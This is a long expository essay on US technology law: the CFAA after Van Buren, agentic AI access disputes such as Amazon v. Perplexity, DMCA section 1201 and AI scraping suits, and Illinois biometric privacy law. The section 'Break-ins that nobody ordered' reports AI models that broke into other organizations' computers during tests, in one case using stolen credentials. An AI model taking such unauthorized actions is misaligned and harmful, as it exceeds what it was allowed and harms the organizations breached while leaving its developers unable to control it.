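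Justice Thomas, in dissent, was less alarmed than the majority by the breadth of the government's reading, since federal law already criminalizes many trivial acts, including removing a grain of sand from the National Mall. At oral argument, Justice Alito had asked whether a narrow reading would leave too little protection against insiders such as a bank's fraud detection staff.

The dissent is persuasive on the facts of the case. Van Buren was much more like the people federal auditors had caught selling criminal records in 1993 than like a hacker. But the property analogy lets the owner decide what the permission covers, and the owner of most computers is a company whose lawyers write the terms. Thomas answered, in effect, that many crimes are defined broadly and prosecutors use judgment, but prosecutors' judgment does not help someone sued by a private company.

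### What counts as a closed gate?

Footnote 8 of the majority opinion left open whether the inquiry "turns only on technological (or 'code-based') limitations on access" or also on contracts and policies. This puzzled readers, because the Court had just refused to uphold a man's conviction for breaking a policy. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, says he was puzzled at first too. The footnote cites his brief urging the code-based approach.

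The Congressional Research Service sets out several ways to interpret the decision. A written rule might count as a limit on access if it closes off an area completely, rather than only limiting the reasons for entering it. An employee who plays solitaire on a work computer would then be safe under a "business use only" policy, but might commit a crime if the policy banned anyone from opening the games folder. The test might instead be mainly technical, with written terms helping to interpret the technology, so that a password would not shut out people whom the company allows to share it. Or the Court may have wanted to leave room for earlier rulings that a company can end someone's permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter.

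Under the first of these readings, companies could reword their policies to recover much of what they lost. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, doubts that rewording would work, because the majority rejected the government's similar attempt to distinguish "using a confidential database" for a forbidden purpose from using the information in it for that purpose. Kerr points to footnote 9, in which the Court suggested that authorization depends on whether a user's credentials get them past the gate. He expected lower courts to work out which barriers are real and which are only "speed bumps".

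Ohm also expected courts to ignore terms of service, because a gate should be visible and a clause buried in a contract is not. Unlike most commentators, he argued that if the law gives force to a password, it should give the same force to a letter telling a particular user that access is over. On this view, people who would protect only the password overlook that code is also just a way for an owner to refuse access. A letter gives clearer notice than many technical barriers do, but a company can send one cheaply, and as easily to a critic or a competitor as to a thief.

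### How the lower courts have answered

*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* tested Ohm's question about letters. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles, meaning it copied them automatically, and analysed them for employers who wanted to know which workers might leave. LinkedIn put up technical blocks and sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop, and hiQ asked a court to declare that it was not violating the CFAA. After *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit to reconsider.

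In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit again sided with hiQ. It reasoned that the act's ban on access "without authorization" applies only to computers that require permission, not to those open to everyone. Anyone with a browser could read the profiles, so on that reasoning LinkedIn's letter could not make hiQ's access unauthorized. The ruling was preliminary, and the court held only that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the act applied.

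The CFAA can still apply to pages behind a login. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to enter Facebook through users' accounts after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop, and *hiQ* left that decision standing. Later in 2022, the trial court found that the company hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. The settlement also let LinkedIn establish CFAA liability for using fake accounts to reach password-protected pages.

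In 2025 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, gave the clearest ruling on whether breaking workplace rules violates the CFAA. Nicole Durenleau, who worked for the debt collection firm NRA Group, was at home ill when she had a colleague, Jamie Badaczewski, log in with her credentials and send her a spreadsheet of work passwords. NRA Group sued both women under the CFAA and lost. The court held that, without evidence of "code-based hacking", a current employee's breach of computer-use policies cannot support a claim under the act. The women had broken company policies, but "the gates were up", meaning they were allowed to use the systems. The law firm Ogletree notes that the court also worried about letting employers set the limits of federal criminal law.

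NRA Group had a reasonable objection concerning Badaczewski, who had used another person's password. In its *Application to Recall and Stay Mandate to Justice Alito* (2025), the firm argued that the Third Circuit had narrowed the act against its plain language and demanded too much proof of her state of mind. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 30 March 2026 (Mealey's, *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers*, 2026), so the question in footnote 8 still has no answer that binds the whole country. The Third Circuit's holding covers only current employees. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit upheld David Nosal's conviction on charges that former colleagues used a current employee's login to get back into their old firm's database.

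The requirement to show $5,000 in losses has become a second obstacle for private plaintiffs. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the act by collecting fare data from the part of Ryanair's website that requires a login. The judge set the verdict aside in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved enough loss. *Van Buren* had made loss harder to prove by describing it in terms of technical harm.

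### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department rewrote its policy on when to bring charges under the act. Federal prosecutors may no longer charge someone just for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's rules on computer use. They can generally charge a person with exceeding authorized access only if the computer's owner has divided it into areas through code or configuration. For its own cases, the department thereby adopted something close to the code-based test that the Court had left undecided in footnote 8. The policy gives prosecutors more room to charge access "without authorization", because a clear written demand to stop can still end a person's permission.

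The policy also tells prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. It defines this as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to make that kind of system safer. The department took the definition from an exemption to section 1201, the federal ban on breaking digital locks. The policy does not protect someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before they charge anyone under the act.

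A charging policy is less binding than a court ruling. Defendants cannot enforce it in court, and a later attorney general can withdraw it without asking Congress. It does not apply to state prosecutors or private plaintiffs. When the government cited its earlier policy as reassurance in *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court noted that the policy said only that prosecution "may not be warranted" for breaches of terms of service, which did not rule it out.

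The change was probably modest for security researchers. Mayer's study of the 2012 cases found that prosecutors rarely charged them, so the Justice Department's charging policy mostly put existing restraint in writing. A researcher who embarrasses a company by probing its software still risks a civil suit, in which the company can count the cost of investigating the intrusion towards the $5,000 loss it must show.

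### How much the ruling narrowed

Ohm thought *Van Buren* could "dramatically decrease" the number of civil and criminal CFAA cases. By a rough estimate from Mayer's data, about seven in ten of the 2012 civil filings, and the charges against about half of the criminal defendants, would fail if every court required a technical barrier, because they involved none.

The real effect must be smaller. By 2021 the narrow reading was already law in California, New York and Virginia, among other states. Lawyers also adapt, and a plaintiff who once complained about a departing employee's motives can look for a folder the employee had no permission to open. A count like Mayer's for the years after 2021 would test this directly. It would have to include state courts, because some claims may have moved there from federal court.

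Employers have plenty of other claims, and many of those in Mayer's study had already added contract or trade secret claims to their CFAA suits. Since 2016 trade secret owners have been able to sue under federal law, so they no longer need the CFAA to get into federal court. (The Third Circuit did limit this in Durenleau's case by holding that the passwords were not trade secrets.)

State computer crime laws can be broader than the federal act. Georgia, where Van Buren worked, defines use "without authority" to include going beyond any permission the owner gave, which seems to cover searching a police database for money. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit read California's computer crime statute to cover people who log in properly and then take or use data without permission. *Van Buren* interpreted only the federal act, so state courts can still read their own laws this broadly.

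Among federal laws, the Congressional Research Service lists wire fraud, trade secret theft, espionage and the rules on health records as possible substitutes, depending on what the insider took and why. A jury had also convicted Van Buren of honest-services fraud, which *Skilling* limits to bribes and kickbacks. The Eleventh Circuit threw out that conviction because of faulty jury instructions but allowed a new trial. Taking money to run a search can be close to taking a bribe. It is harder to find a serious federal charge for an official like Rodriguez, who took no money and looked people up for personal reasons. Such cases were the most common pattern in the prosecutions Mayer studied. For them, the courts' narrower reading of the act opened a gap between the act and the conduct it targeted, which Congress has so far not closed.

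### A shopping assistant with the customer's password

Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company, raised the question of who is accessing the computer, which *Van Buren* had not addressed. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, browse products and buy them on the customer's instructions. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before the browser's release that it would not authorize such products. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's computer crime statute.

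Amazon won at first. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated both laws, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold and heard the appeal in June. Stockopedia reports that Judge Eric Tung suggested the user might be giving a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

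On 4 August 2026 the panel lifted the injunction, for reasons McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The act applies to "whoever" gains access, and that word means a person or a company. The court wrote that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was the one using the tool, so on this record Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. The California claim failed for the same reason, although that statute is broader. The panel also invoked the rule of lenity, because Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an AI agent.

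The holding is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. They did not decide whether the access was unauthorized or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The law firm ZwillGen adds that they did not rule out a developer controlling an agent enough to be the one accessing a computer. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments appear with McCarthy's article, thinks courts will now look closely at how much a provider does for its users. A provider that does too much becomes the actor, but nobody knows where that threshold is.

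Goldman also asks what the ruling means for customers, since it treats them as the ones gaining access. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate them through its terms of service. A customer who breaks a term against AI agents may be in breach of contract, but a CFAA claim against that customer looks weak under *Van Buren*, because the customer is entitled to open the account and the term restricts only how they do so.

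The Ninth Circuit rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law, as LinkedIn had. It filed an amended complaint on 21 September and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). It also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told users that an unauthorized agent violated its conditions of use. The accusation about the servers could also matter under the CFAA, because the panel's decision depended on a record in which customers did the accessing.

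### Break-ins that nobody ordered

The dispute with Amazon was about an agent doing what its user asked. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests, in one case by using stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No version of the gates test would excuse this, because even the narrowest of the three, the code-based theory, covers getting past a login with stolen credentials. Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports of what happened would read like an indictment with a confession in it if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

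The obstacle to prosecution is the required mental state. The offence requires someone to access a computer intentionally, and a Justice Department rule says prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant "was aware of the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). No person at these companies told the models to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit who helped to develop its protection for security research, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present statute. Experts interviewed for *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) also expected any criminal case to face an extremely high burden.

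The act's provision on accidental damage does not remove this limit, because it applies only to outsiders who meant to gain access. The best-known case about self-directed software also depended on intended access. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed many machines. He had not meant to crash them, but the Second Circuit upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no permission to access.

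The Perplexity ruling could count against the AI companies on a separate point. If an agent is only a tool, a company cannot easily argue that the agent broke in and the company did not. During a test, the company is the user because there is no customer. This reasoning might settle who gained access, though the Ninth Circuit limited its holding to Amazon's facts. It would not show that the company intended the access.

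Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argues that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it did not know what its models could do. This is a strong argument about knowledge, but the offence of obtaining information has required intent since 1986, and knowing that a model might break in falls well short of intending it to. A company would be in a worse position if it repeated a test with the same faulty isolation, practically certain that the model would break in again.

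Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, offered Tucker a comparison that fits a different kind of law, the law of accidents. A tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even if the owner didn't want it to hurt anyone. A victim who sues under that law has to prove carelessness, or sometimes only that the owner was responsible for controlling the danger.

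## How did a ban on breaking copy protection reach printer cartridges and garage door openers?

Like the CFAA, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) is a law about getting past barriers, in this case digital locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. Congress banned breaking these locks in 1998 because copyright owners feared piracy. Within five years, a printer maker and a garage door company had used the ban to sue competitors who had pirated nothing. They could try this because the text does not require a plaintiff to show that anyone infringed a copyright.

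### What Congress wanted in 1998

A digital copy is as good as the original and costs almost nothing to send to a stranger. Publishers responded with digital locks, but users with enough skill can get past them. Armstrong (2008) explains in *Fair Circumvention* that this weakness was the usual reason for wanting a law to back up the locks.

In 1995, a working group led by Bruce Lehman, the patent commissioner under President Bill Clinton, proposed banning devices that circumvent copy protection. The idea met resistance in Congress, so the administration took it to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for copyright and patents. Two WIPO treaties of 1996 oblige member countries to provide "adequate legal protection" against people who circumvent the measures authors use in exercising their rights. The treaties cover measures that restrict acts neither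 the author nor the law permits, so their wording doesn't cover a lock that only prevents a lawful use.

American law arguably met this standard already, since breaking a lock to infringe was illegal. At a House hearing, Representative Rick Boucher asked Lehman whether the country could comply by banning conduct and leaving devices alone. Lehman answered that in his personal view it could, but that this would greatly reduce the treaties' value and expose American products to "universal piracy". Herman and Gandy, in *Catch 1201*, call the strategy policy laundering, or presenting a domestic goal as an international obligation. They also describe a trade in which telephone and internet companies accepted the ban in return for limits on their liability when customers infringed. At most 3 of the 37 witnesses at two House hearings spoke for the general public.

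Some lawmakers worried that locks would create a "pay-per-use" society, and Congress added a process for granting exemptions. Herman and Gandy conclude that section 1201 had no primary intent, only "a clash of hopes and wishes". That is a fair account of the disagreement over how much lawful use the locks could block. It goes too far if applied to the law's target, because both sides were arguing about films, music, books and software, and about people who copied them.

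### Three bans and few exceptions

| Ban | What it forbids | Can an exemption lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Getting past a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work | Yes, for three years at a time |
| Access tools | Making or supplying tools that get past access controls | No |
| Copy tools | Making or supplying tools that get past measures protecting a copyright owner's rights, such as copy controls | No |

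A tool violates the bans if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. Section 1201 does not forbid a person to get past a copy control. Congress left that to ordinary copyright law, under which copying a clip for a review may be fair use, a defence for purposes such as criticism and teaching. But many locks control both access and copying. Courts have treated the encryption on DVDs as an access control, so a scholar who breaks it to quote 15 seconds of a film needs an exemption.

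A measure controls access if users ordinarily need to supply information or go through some process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumventing it means decrypting, bypassing or otherwise avoiding it without that authority. Neither definition mentions infringement. Herman and Gandy point out that someone who buys a program, loses the serial number and bypasses the installer's request for it violates the ban, even if they install the program on only one computer. A seller of circumvention tools is liable even if no customer infringes.

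The section preserves the defences to copyright infringement, including fair use, but they are little help to someone accused of circumvention, which is a separate wrong. Congress had notice of this, since a House committee report quoted copyright professors who warned that the bill would create "paracopyright", a new layer of control over conduct that copyright had left alone.

Congress wrote narrow exceptions for libraries, law enforcement, encryption research, security testing and a few other activities. The exception for reverse engineering, or taking a program apart to learn how it works, covers only what is necessary to make an independently created program work with others. Anyone injured by a violation can sue and claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving a loss. Wilful violations for profit are crimes.

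### A magazine and the DVD code

In 1999 a Norwegian teenager and his online collaborators released DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs. *2600*, a magazine for hackers, posted it on its website while covering the dispute over the law. Eight film studios sued the magazine in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, though they did not accuse it of copying any film.

The defendants argued that people needed DeCSS to play their own discs on computers running Linux and to make fair use of films. In 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan in New York rejected both arguments, reasoning that Congress had considered fair use and provided the exceptions and the exemption process instead of a general defence. He barred the magazine from posting the program or linking to it. The Second Circuit upheld the order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It held that fair use does not guarantee a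 person's preferred method of copying, since a critic could still film the screen. It accepted that computer code is speech but thought the law regulated what the code does.

The magazine was not pirating films, but a program that unlocks films for anyone who downloads it was close to what Congress meant to ban. The lasting effect of the case was the court's reading of the statute. If the reason for breaking a lock is irrelevant, the kind of product it protects may be irrelevant too.

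### Toner and garage doors

Lexmark sold discounted toner cartridges for some of its printers on the condition that customers return them after one use. A chip on the cartridge exchanged a code with the printer, which would not work without it. Static Control Components made a chip that imitated the exchange, so that other companies could refill and sell the cartridges. Lexmark argued that the exchange controlled access to two copyrighted programs, one that ran the printer and another that estimated how much toner was left.

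A federal court in Kentucky agreed in 2003. It viewed the right to prevent unauthorized access as "separate and distinct" from the rights that copyright gives (Jeweler, 2004, *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering*). On that view, which was a reasonable reading of the statute's words, the exchange was just the kind of measure the statute protects.

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and neighbouring states, reversed the decision in 2004. It found that the toner program, only a few dozen bytes long, was probably too simple for copyright, so the lock on it did not guard a protected work. The printer program could have a copyright, but anyone who bought a printer could read the code straight from its memory. The court compared the exchange to locking the back door of a house but not the front. The exchange blocked only the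 use of the printer, and the judges found no sign that Congress had wanted to protect consumer goods this way.

Under this open-door theory, the ban does not protect a lock if the work is already available by another route. This limit is modest because a manufacturer can escape it by encrypting its code. One of the judges, Gilbert Merritt, wanted to go further and make plaintiffs prove that the defendant meant to pirate a work.

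The Federal Circuit, which mainly hears patent appeals, had set a stronger limit two months earlier. Chamberlain sold garage door openers whose remote controls sent a different code each time. Skylink sold a universal remote that could operate them, and Chamberlain sued, arguing that the remote bypassed a control on access to the opener's software. The court held that section 1201 bans only access that is reasonably related to the protections copyright provides. Homeowners were entitled to run the software in their own openers, so Skylink's remote did not help anyone infringe copyright. Under a broader reading, the court reasoned, a manufacturer could add one copyrighted sentence to any product, wrap it in trivial encryption and stop customers from using rival accessories.

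Both plaintiffs had tried to control a market for accessories, and both lost. Lexmark later tried to stop cartridge refills with patent law and lost in the Supreme Court in 2017.

### Why courts still disagree about infringement

*Chamberlain*'s requirement of a link to infringement prevents most of the law's spread beyond its purpose, but it is hard to find in the statute's text. The Ninth Circuit refused to adopt the requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of the online game *World of Warcraft* for its users. Blizzard, the game's publisher, used software called Warden to detect and block such programs.

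The court held that players who used Glider broke their agreement with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. It still found that MDY had violated the ban on access tools. The court accepted the open-door theory for the game's code and its separate images and sounds, because players already had these on their own computers. But players could reach the live game world only through Blizzard's servers, and Warden controlled that access.

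The Ninth Circuit relied mainly on the statute's wording. The bans on circumvention and access tools refer to a "work protected under this title", while the ban on copy tools refers to a "right of a copyright owner". The court concluded that Congress had linked only the copy-tool ban to infringement. The Federal Circuit had relied on the clause preserving fair use, reasoning that it would mean little if a publisher could cancel fair use by adding a lock. Each court's reading gives almost no effect to the words the other relied on, and the Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

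Armstrong thinks courts on both sides have written opinions that are hard to reconcile with the statute. He wants judges to admit that they are creating an exception for "fair circumvention" and to develop it case by case, as they once developed fair use. That would be more candid, but the Ninth Circuit's objection would remain, because Congress wrote a list of exceptions and this one is not on it.

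### Asking permission every three years

Congress's remedy for overreach is the exemption process. Every three years the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, hears requests and recommends exemptions to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. An exemption lets people break the copy protection on a "class" of works, but nobody may sell them the tools to do it.

Herman and Gandy studied the first two rounds, in 2000 and 2003. They set aside 465 submissions of a page or less and searched the remaining 466 documents for claims about what Congress intended. They coded the 110 documents this search produced by hand, finding that 60 supported exemptions and 41 opposed them, and compared them with 99 sections of the officials' rulings and recommendations.

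| Argument | Supporters (60) | Opponents (41) | Official sections (99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 is meant to preserve fair use | 50 | 0 | 13 |
| Supporters have not met their burden of proof | 0 | 33 | 57 |
| Supporters' arguments are irrelevant in this process | 0 | 18 | 37 |

Supporters talked about the purposes of copyright while opponents talked about procedure, and the officials mostly reasoned like the opponents. People with no affiliation wrote 37 percent of the 466 documents, but only 4 percent of their submissions were hearing testimony, compared with 46 percent of media companies' submissions.

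The counts do not prove bias. Officials who reject a weak request will write that it lacked proof. The 2003 recommendations and ruling cover the same decisions, which means much of the reasoning appears twice. The counts also come from critics who want Congress to scrap the process.

Their account of the burden of proof is stronger evidence. The statute protects users who are "adversely affected" by the ban. The Register, Marybeth Peters, required a "substantial" adverse effect, a word she took from a report the House Judiciary Committee wrote after the House passed the bill. That committee had wanted a stricter ban. The Commerce Department, which Peters had to consult, objected that her standard was higher than Congress intended. She replied that "substantial" only summarized the standard in an earlier committee report, "distinct, verifiable, and measurable impacts".

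Peters approved two exemptions in 2000 and four in 2003. One let blind readers use read-aloud software on locked e-books, even though they could scan printed copies. She refused one for extra material on DVDs, where users also had an alternative at some cost and trouble. Later rounds were more generous, and by 2024 the exemptions covered repairing restaurant ice cream machines. After the Librarian let an exemption for unlocking mobile phones lapse for new phones, Congress restored it by statute in 2014.

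### Did the law do its job?

EFF's *Unintended Consequences*, the best-known argument against section 1201, is a catalogue of incidents. In 2000 a music industry group invited the public to defeat its watermarks, which let software recognize recordings. Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues succeeded, but they withdrew their paper after the group threatened them under the DMCA for trying to present it. J. Alex Halderman, a graduate student, received a threat for reporting that holding down the shift key defeated a CD lock. He later spent several weeks talking to lawyers before revealing security holes in Sony BMG's discs. A publisher dropped engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang's book on the Xbox.

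EFF, which litigates against the DMCA, collected incidents in which companies had used the law against people other than pirates. The list cannot show what share of all uses these incidents make up. Companies dropped several of the threats after the press noticed, and the toner and garage door companies lost in court. But most of the disputes ended with a letter, so the list includes cases that a count of judgments would miss.

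The Copyright Office's general counsel, however, told a Senate subcommittee that the law had "largely operated as originally envisioned by Congress" (Smith, 2020, *Statement of Regan A. Smith*). Supporters argue that the ban gave the public more to watch and read, because studios and publishers would not have licensed digital works without legal backing for their locks. This argument has some force for DVDs. They went on sale in the United States before the DMCA passed, but once DeCSS existed, only the law kept cheap copying machines out of ordinary shops. Music is evidence against the argument, because record labels had dropped the locks from most downloads by 2009 and kept selling the downloads.

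Neither side has good evidence about what would have happened without the ban. Both could be right, if the ban protected films while firms also tried to use it against competing toner cartridges. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Study* (2017) found the basic framework sound but recommended wider exceptions for security research and new ones for repair.

### Testing AI models

In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study generative AI systems for bias and other harmful output. Some of this work requires getting a model to ignore its safeguards, which they feared a developer could call circumvention. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the request in writing. The Register was now Shira Perlmutter, who in 2003, as a vice president of AOL Time Warner, had called exemptions a "failsafe mechanism" for exceptional circumstances.

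She recommended refusal, mainly because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, such as the power to close accounts, and an exemption from section 1201 would not help with that. The Librarian agreed. She also doubted that much of the research involved circumvention. If she was right, researchers have less to fear from the statute than they thought, but her opinion does not bind a court. The existing exemption for security research still covers those who look for security flaws in AI software.

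A constitutional challenge to the bans failed at about the same time. Huang and Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had sued in 2016 with EFF's help, arguing that the bans violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Huang wanted to sell a device for editing encrypted video. Green wanted to publish a book about security research, which the government conceded he could lawfully do. In August 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected their challenge in *Green v. Department of Justice*, holding that they had not shown enough unconstitutional applications to strike down the bans as a whole. People can still challenge the bans as applied to their own speech.

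### Scraping the web for AI

Many AI companies use automated programs to collect the huge quantities of text and video they need. Copyright owners first sued them for infringement, and the companies argue in response that training a model is fair use. Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold (2026), in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, describe how plaintiffs facing such difficulties turned to section 1201. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading, they don't have to prove infringement, so the law could constrain AI developers even if training is fair use, as Authors Alliance points out in *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025).

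A circumvention claim requires a real barrier. In December 2025 a New York judge ruled against the publisher Ziff Davis on this point in its suit against OpenAI, holding that ignoring a robots.txt file is not circumvention (Sookman, 2025). Such a file lists the parts of a website that automated programs are asked to avoid, but it doesn't block a program that ignores it.

Google and Reddit relied on something closer to a lock, Google's SearchGuard, which uses puzzles and other tests to keep automated programs out of Google's search results. SerpApi, a small company, disguises its programs as ordinary users and sells the results to customers including Perplexity. Reddit sued SerpApi and Perplexity in New York in October 2025 because the results contain excerpts from its users' posts. Google sued SerpApi in California that December.

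Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has twice dismissed Google's anti-circumvention claims against SerpApi. On 20 July 2026, she permanently dismissed the claims over search results that contain no copyrighted material. She also dismissed the claims over results that do, because Google had not alleged that SearchGuard operated "with the authority of the copyright owner[s]" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismisses Google's DMCA anti-circumvention claim v. SerpApi*, 2026). Google then dropped its theories about Shopping and Maps and relied on content it licenses, the remaining basis of the suit according to Rijo (2026) in *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*. The judge dismissed the amended complaint on 9 November and gave Google until 30 November to try again before the dismissal became final. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses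 Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that she did not rule the scraping lawful.

Reddit did better on 31 July 2026, when Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of its case against both defendants go ahead. They had argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to pages any human can read, a version of the open-door theory. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Unlike Google, Reddit had described contract terms that restricted the use of its content and required protection against unauthorized access. Reddit could also sue even though its users own most of the posts, because the statute gives a claim to "any person injured". Engelmayer found a link to infringement, so he did not decide whether the law requires one. He dismissed only the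 copy-tool claim and two state-law claims.

His comparison is imperfect because a house is closed to strangers, while Google shows these pages to any person who requests them. The Lexmark court's example does not fit well either, because the buyer who faced the lock there could read the code without getting past it. SearchGuard distinguishes human visitors from automated ones, which neither the Sixth Circuit nor Congress had to consider.

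The other main group of cases concerns YouTube. Creators have sued Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Apple and others for downloading videos to train AI models. The main dispute is whether YouTube's protections control access or only copying. Nvidia argues that anyone may watch the videos, so any lock must be a copy control, which the law lets people get past. In two early rulings, judges refused to dismiss a claim against Udio, which generates music, and one against Runway, which generates video. Kaplan, who decided the DVD case in 2000, was the judge in the Runway case. According to SDNY Blog, the creators allege that Runway kept changing its internet addresses to avoid YouTube's limits on unusual volumes of requests. Like Engelmayer, the judges decided only that the claims are plausible enough to proceed.

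Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) describes the defendants' conduct as "exactly" what Congress legislated to prevent. This argument is more convincing for the YouTube creators, who own their videos and object to their mass copying. Google and Reddit are mostly protecting other people's work, and Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, sees such suits as attempts to put a "toll booth" on the open web. Gonzalez Rogers kept Google's claim tied to copyright by insisting on copyrighted content and its owners' authority, without having to choose between the Federal and Ninth Circuits.

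## What happened to other technology laws?

The CFAA and section 1201 both define key terms loosely and let companies sue, so their histories do not show which feature did more to spread their use. Four other technology laws combine these features differently. An Illinois law on biometric data and a federal law on automated phone calls let each plaintiff claim a fixed sum, and lawyers filed thousands of suits under them. In 2018 Congress created a crime for websites that promote prostitution and sex trafficking, but prosecutors rarely brought charges under it. Only governments can enforce the federal law on children's online privacy, and its enforcement stayed close to the law's purpose.

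### From the checkout to the time clock

Pay By Touch let shoppers pay by pressing a finger on a scanner. The company behind it filed for bankruptcy in 2008 and left a database of some three million customers' fingerprints. BRG's *Paying with Your Finger* reports no sign that anyone sold or misused them, but legislators could not know that when Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act that year. Civil libertarians initiated the bill, and it passed unanimously, according to ACLU of Illinois' *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* (2025).

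Senator Terry Link's original bill for Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) named Pay By Touch in its findings and covered government agencies as well as businesses. Before passing it, the General Assembly replaced the company's name with "finger-scan technologies", dropped the coverage of government agencies and exempted many financial institutions. In the findings, legislators discussed payments and security screening, and noted that people can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint.

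The rules cover nearly any private organization that collects fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of an eye, hand or face. These organizations must publish a schedule for destroying the data. Before collecting any, they must tell people in writing what they are collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. "Any person aggrieved" can sue and recover, "for each violation", $1,000 if the organization was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally. Plaintiffs who lost more than that can recover their actual losses instead, and winners also recover their legal fees.

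Few people sued under the law at first. Jennifer Riley, a lawyer at Duane Morris, counts about two suits a year from 2008 to 2016 in *Privacy Class Actions Continue To Proliferate As Plaintiffs Search For Winning Theories*. The firm defends companies in such cases. Meanwhile, employers were buying fingerprint time clocks, which stop workers from clocking in for absent friends, and many employers never asked for a written release.

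The word "aggrieved" was an early obstacle for plaintiffs. In 2014 Alexander Rosenbach, aged 14, went on a school trip to a Six Flags amusement park, where he had to scan his thumb to get a season pass. Nobody gave him any paperwork. He never went back, but the park kept his print. His mother sued on his behalf without alleging that anyone had misused it, and an appeals court held that a "technical" violation alone did not make him "aggrieved".

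In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously held that people can sue under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act without showing harm beyond a violation of their rights. The act lets any "aggrieved" person sue, and Illinois courts had long treated people as aggrieved when someone infringed their legal rights, whether or not they lost anything. The court also reasoned that only private plaintiffs can enforce the act, so making them wait for a leak would defeat a law meant to prevent leaks. Maatman, Ahlering and Karasik (2019) counted 151 class actions in the 148 days after the ruling, nearly as many as in the ten years before it.

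The yearly counts below all come from Duane Morris, through Riley, Legal Newsline (2026) and an earlier Legal Newsline article.

| Year | Suits under the Illinois law |
|---|---|
| 2008–2016 | about 2 a year |
| 2017 | 57 |
| 2019 | 321 |
| 2022 | 362 |
| 2023 | 417 |
| 2024 | 427 |
| 2025 | 150 |

### One violation or 1,800

The phrase "for each violation" left unclear what counts as one violation. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the White Castle hamburger chain, had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs and use a work computer. If the company broke the law only the first time it took her print without a release, she could claim $1,000 or $5,000. If it broke the law at every scan, she could claim that amount for each one.

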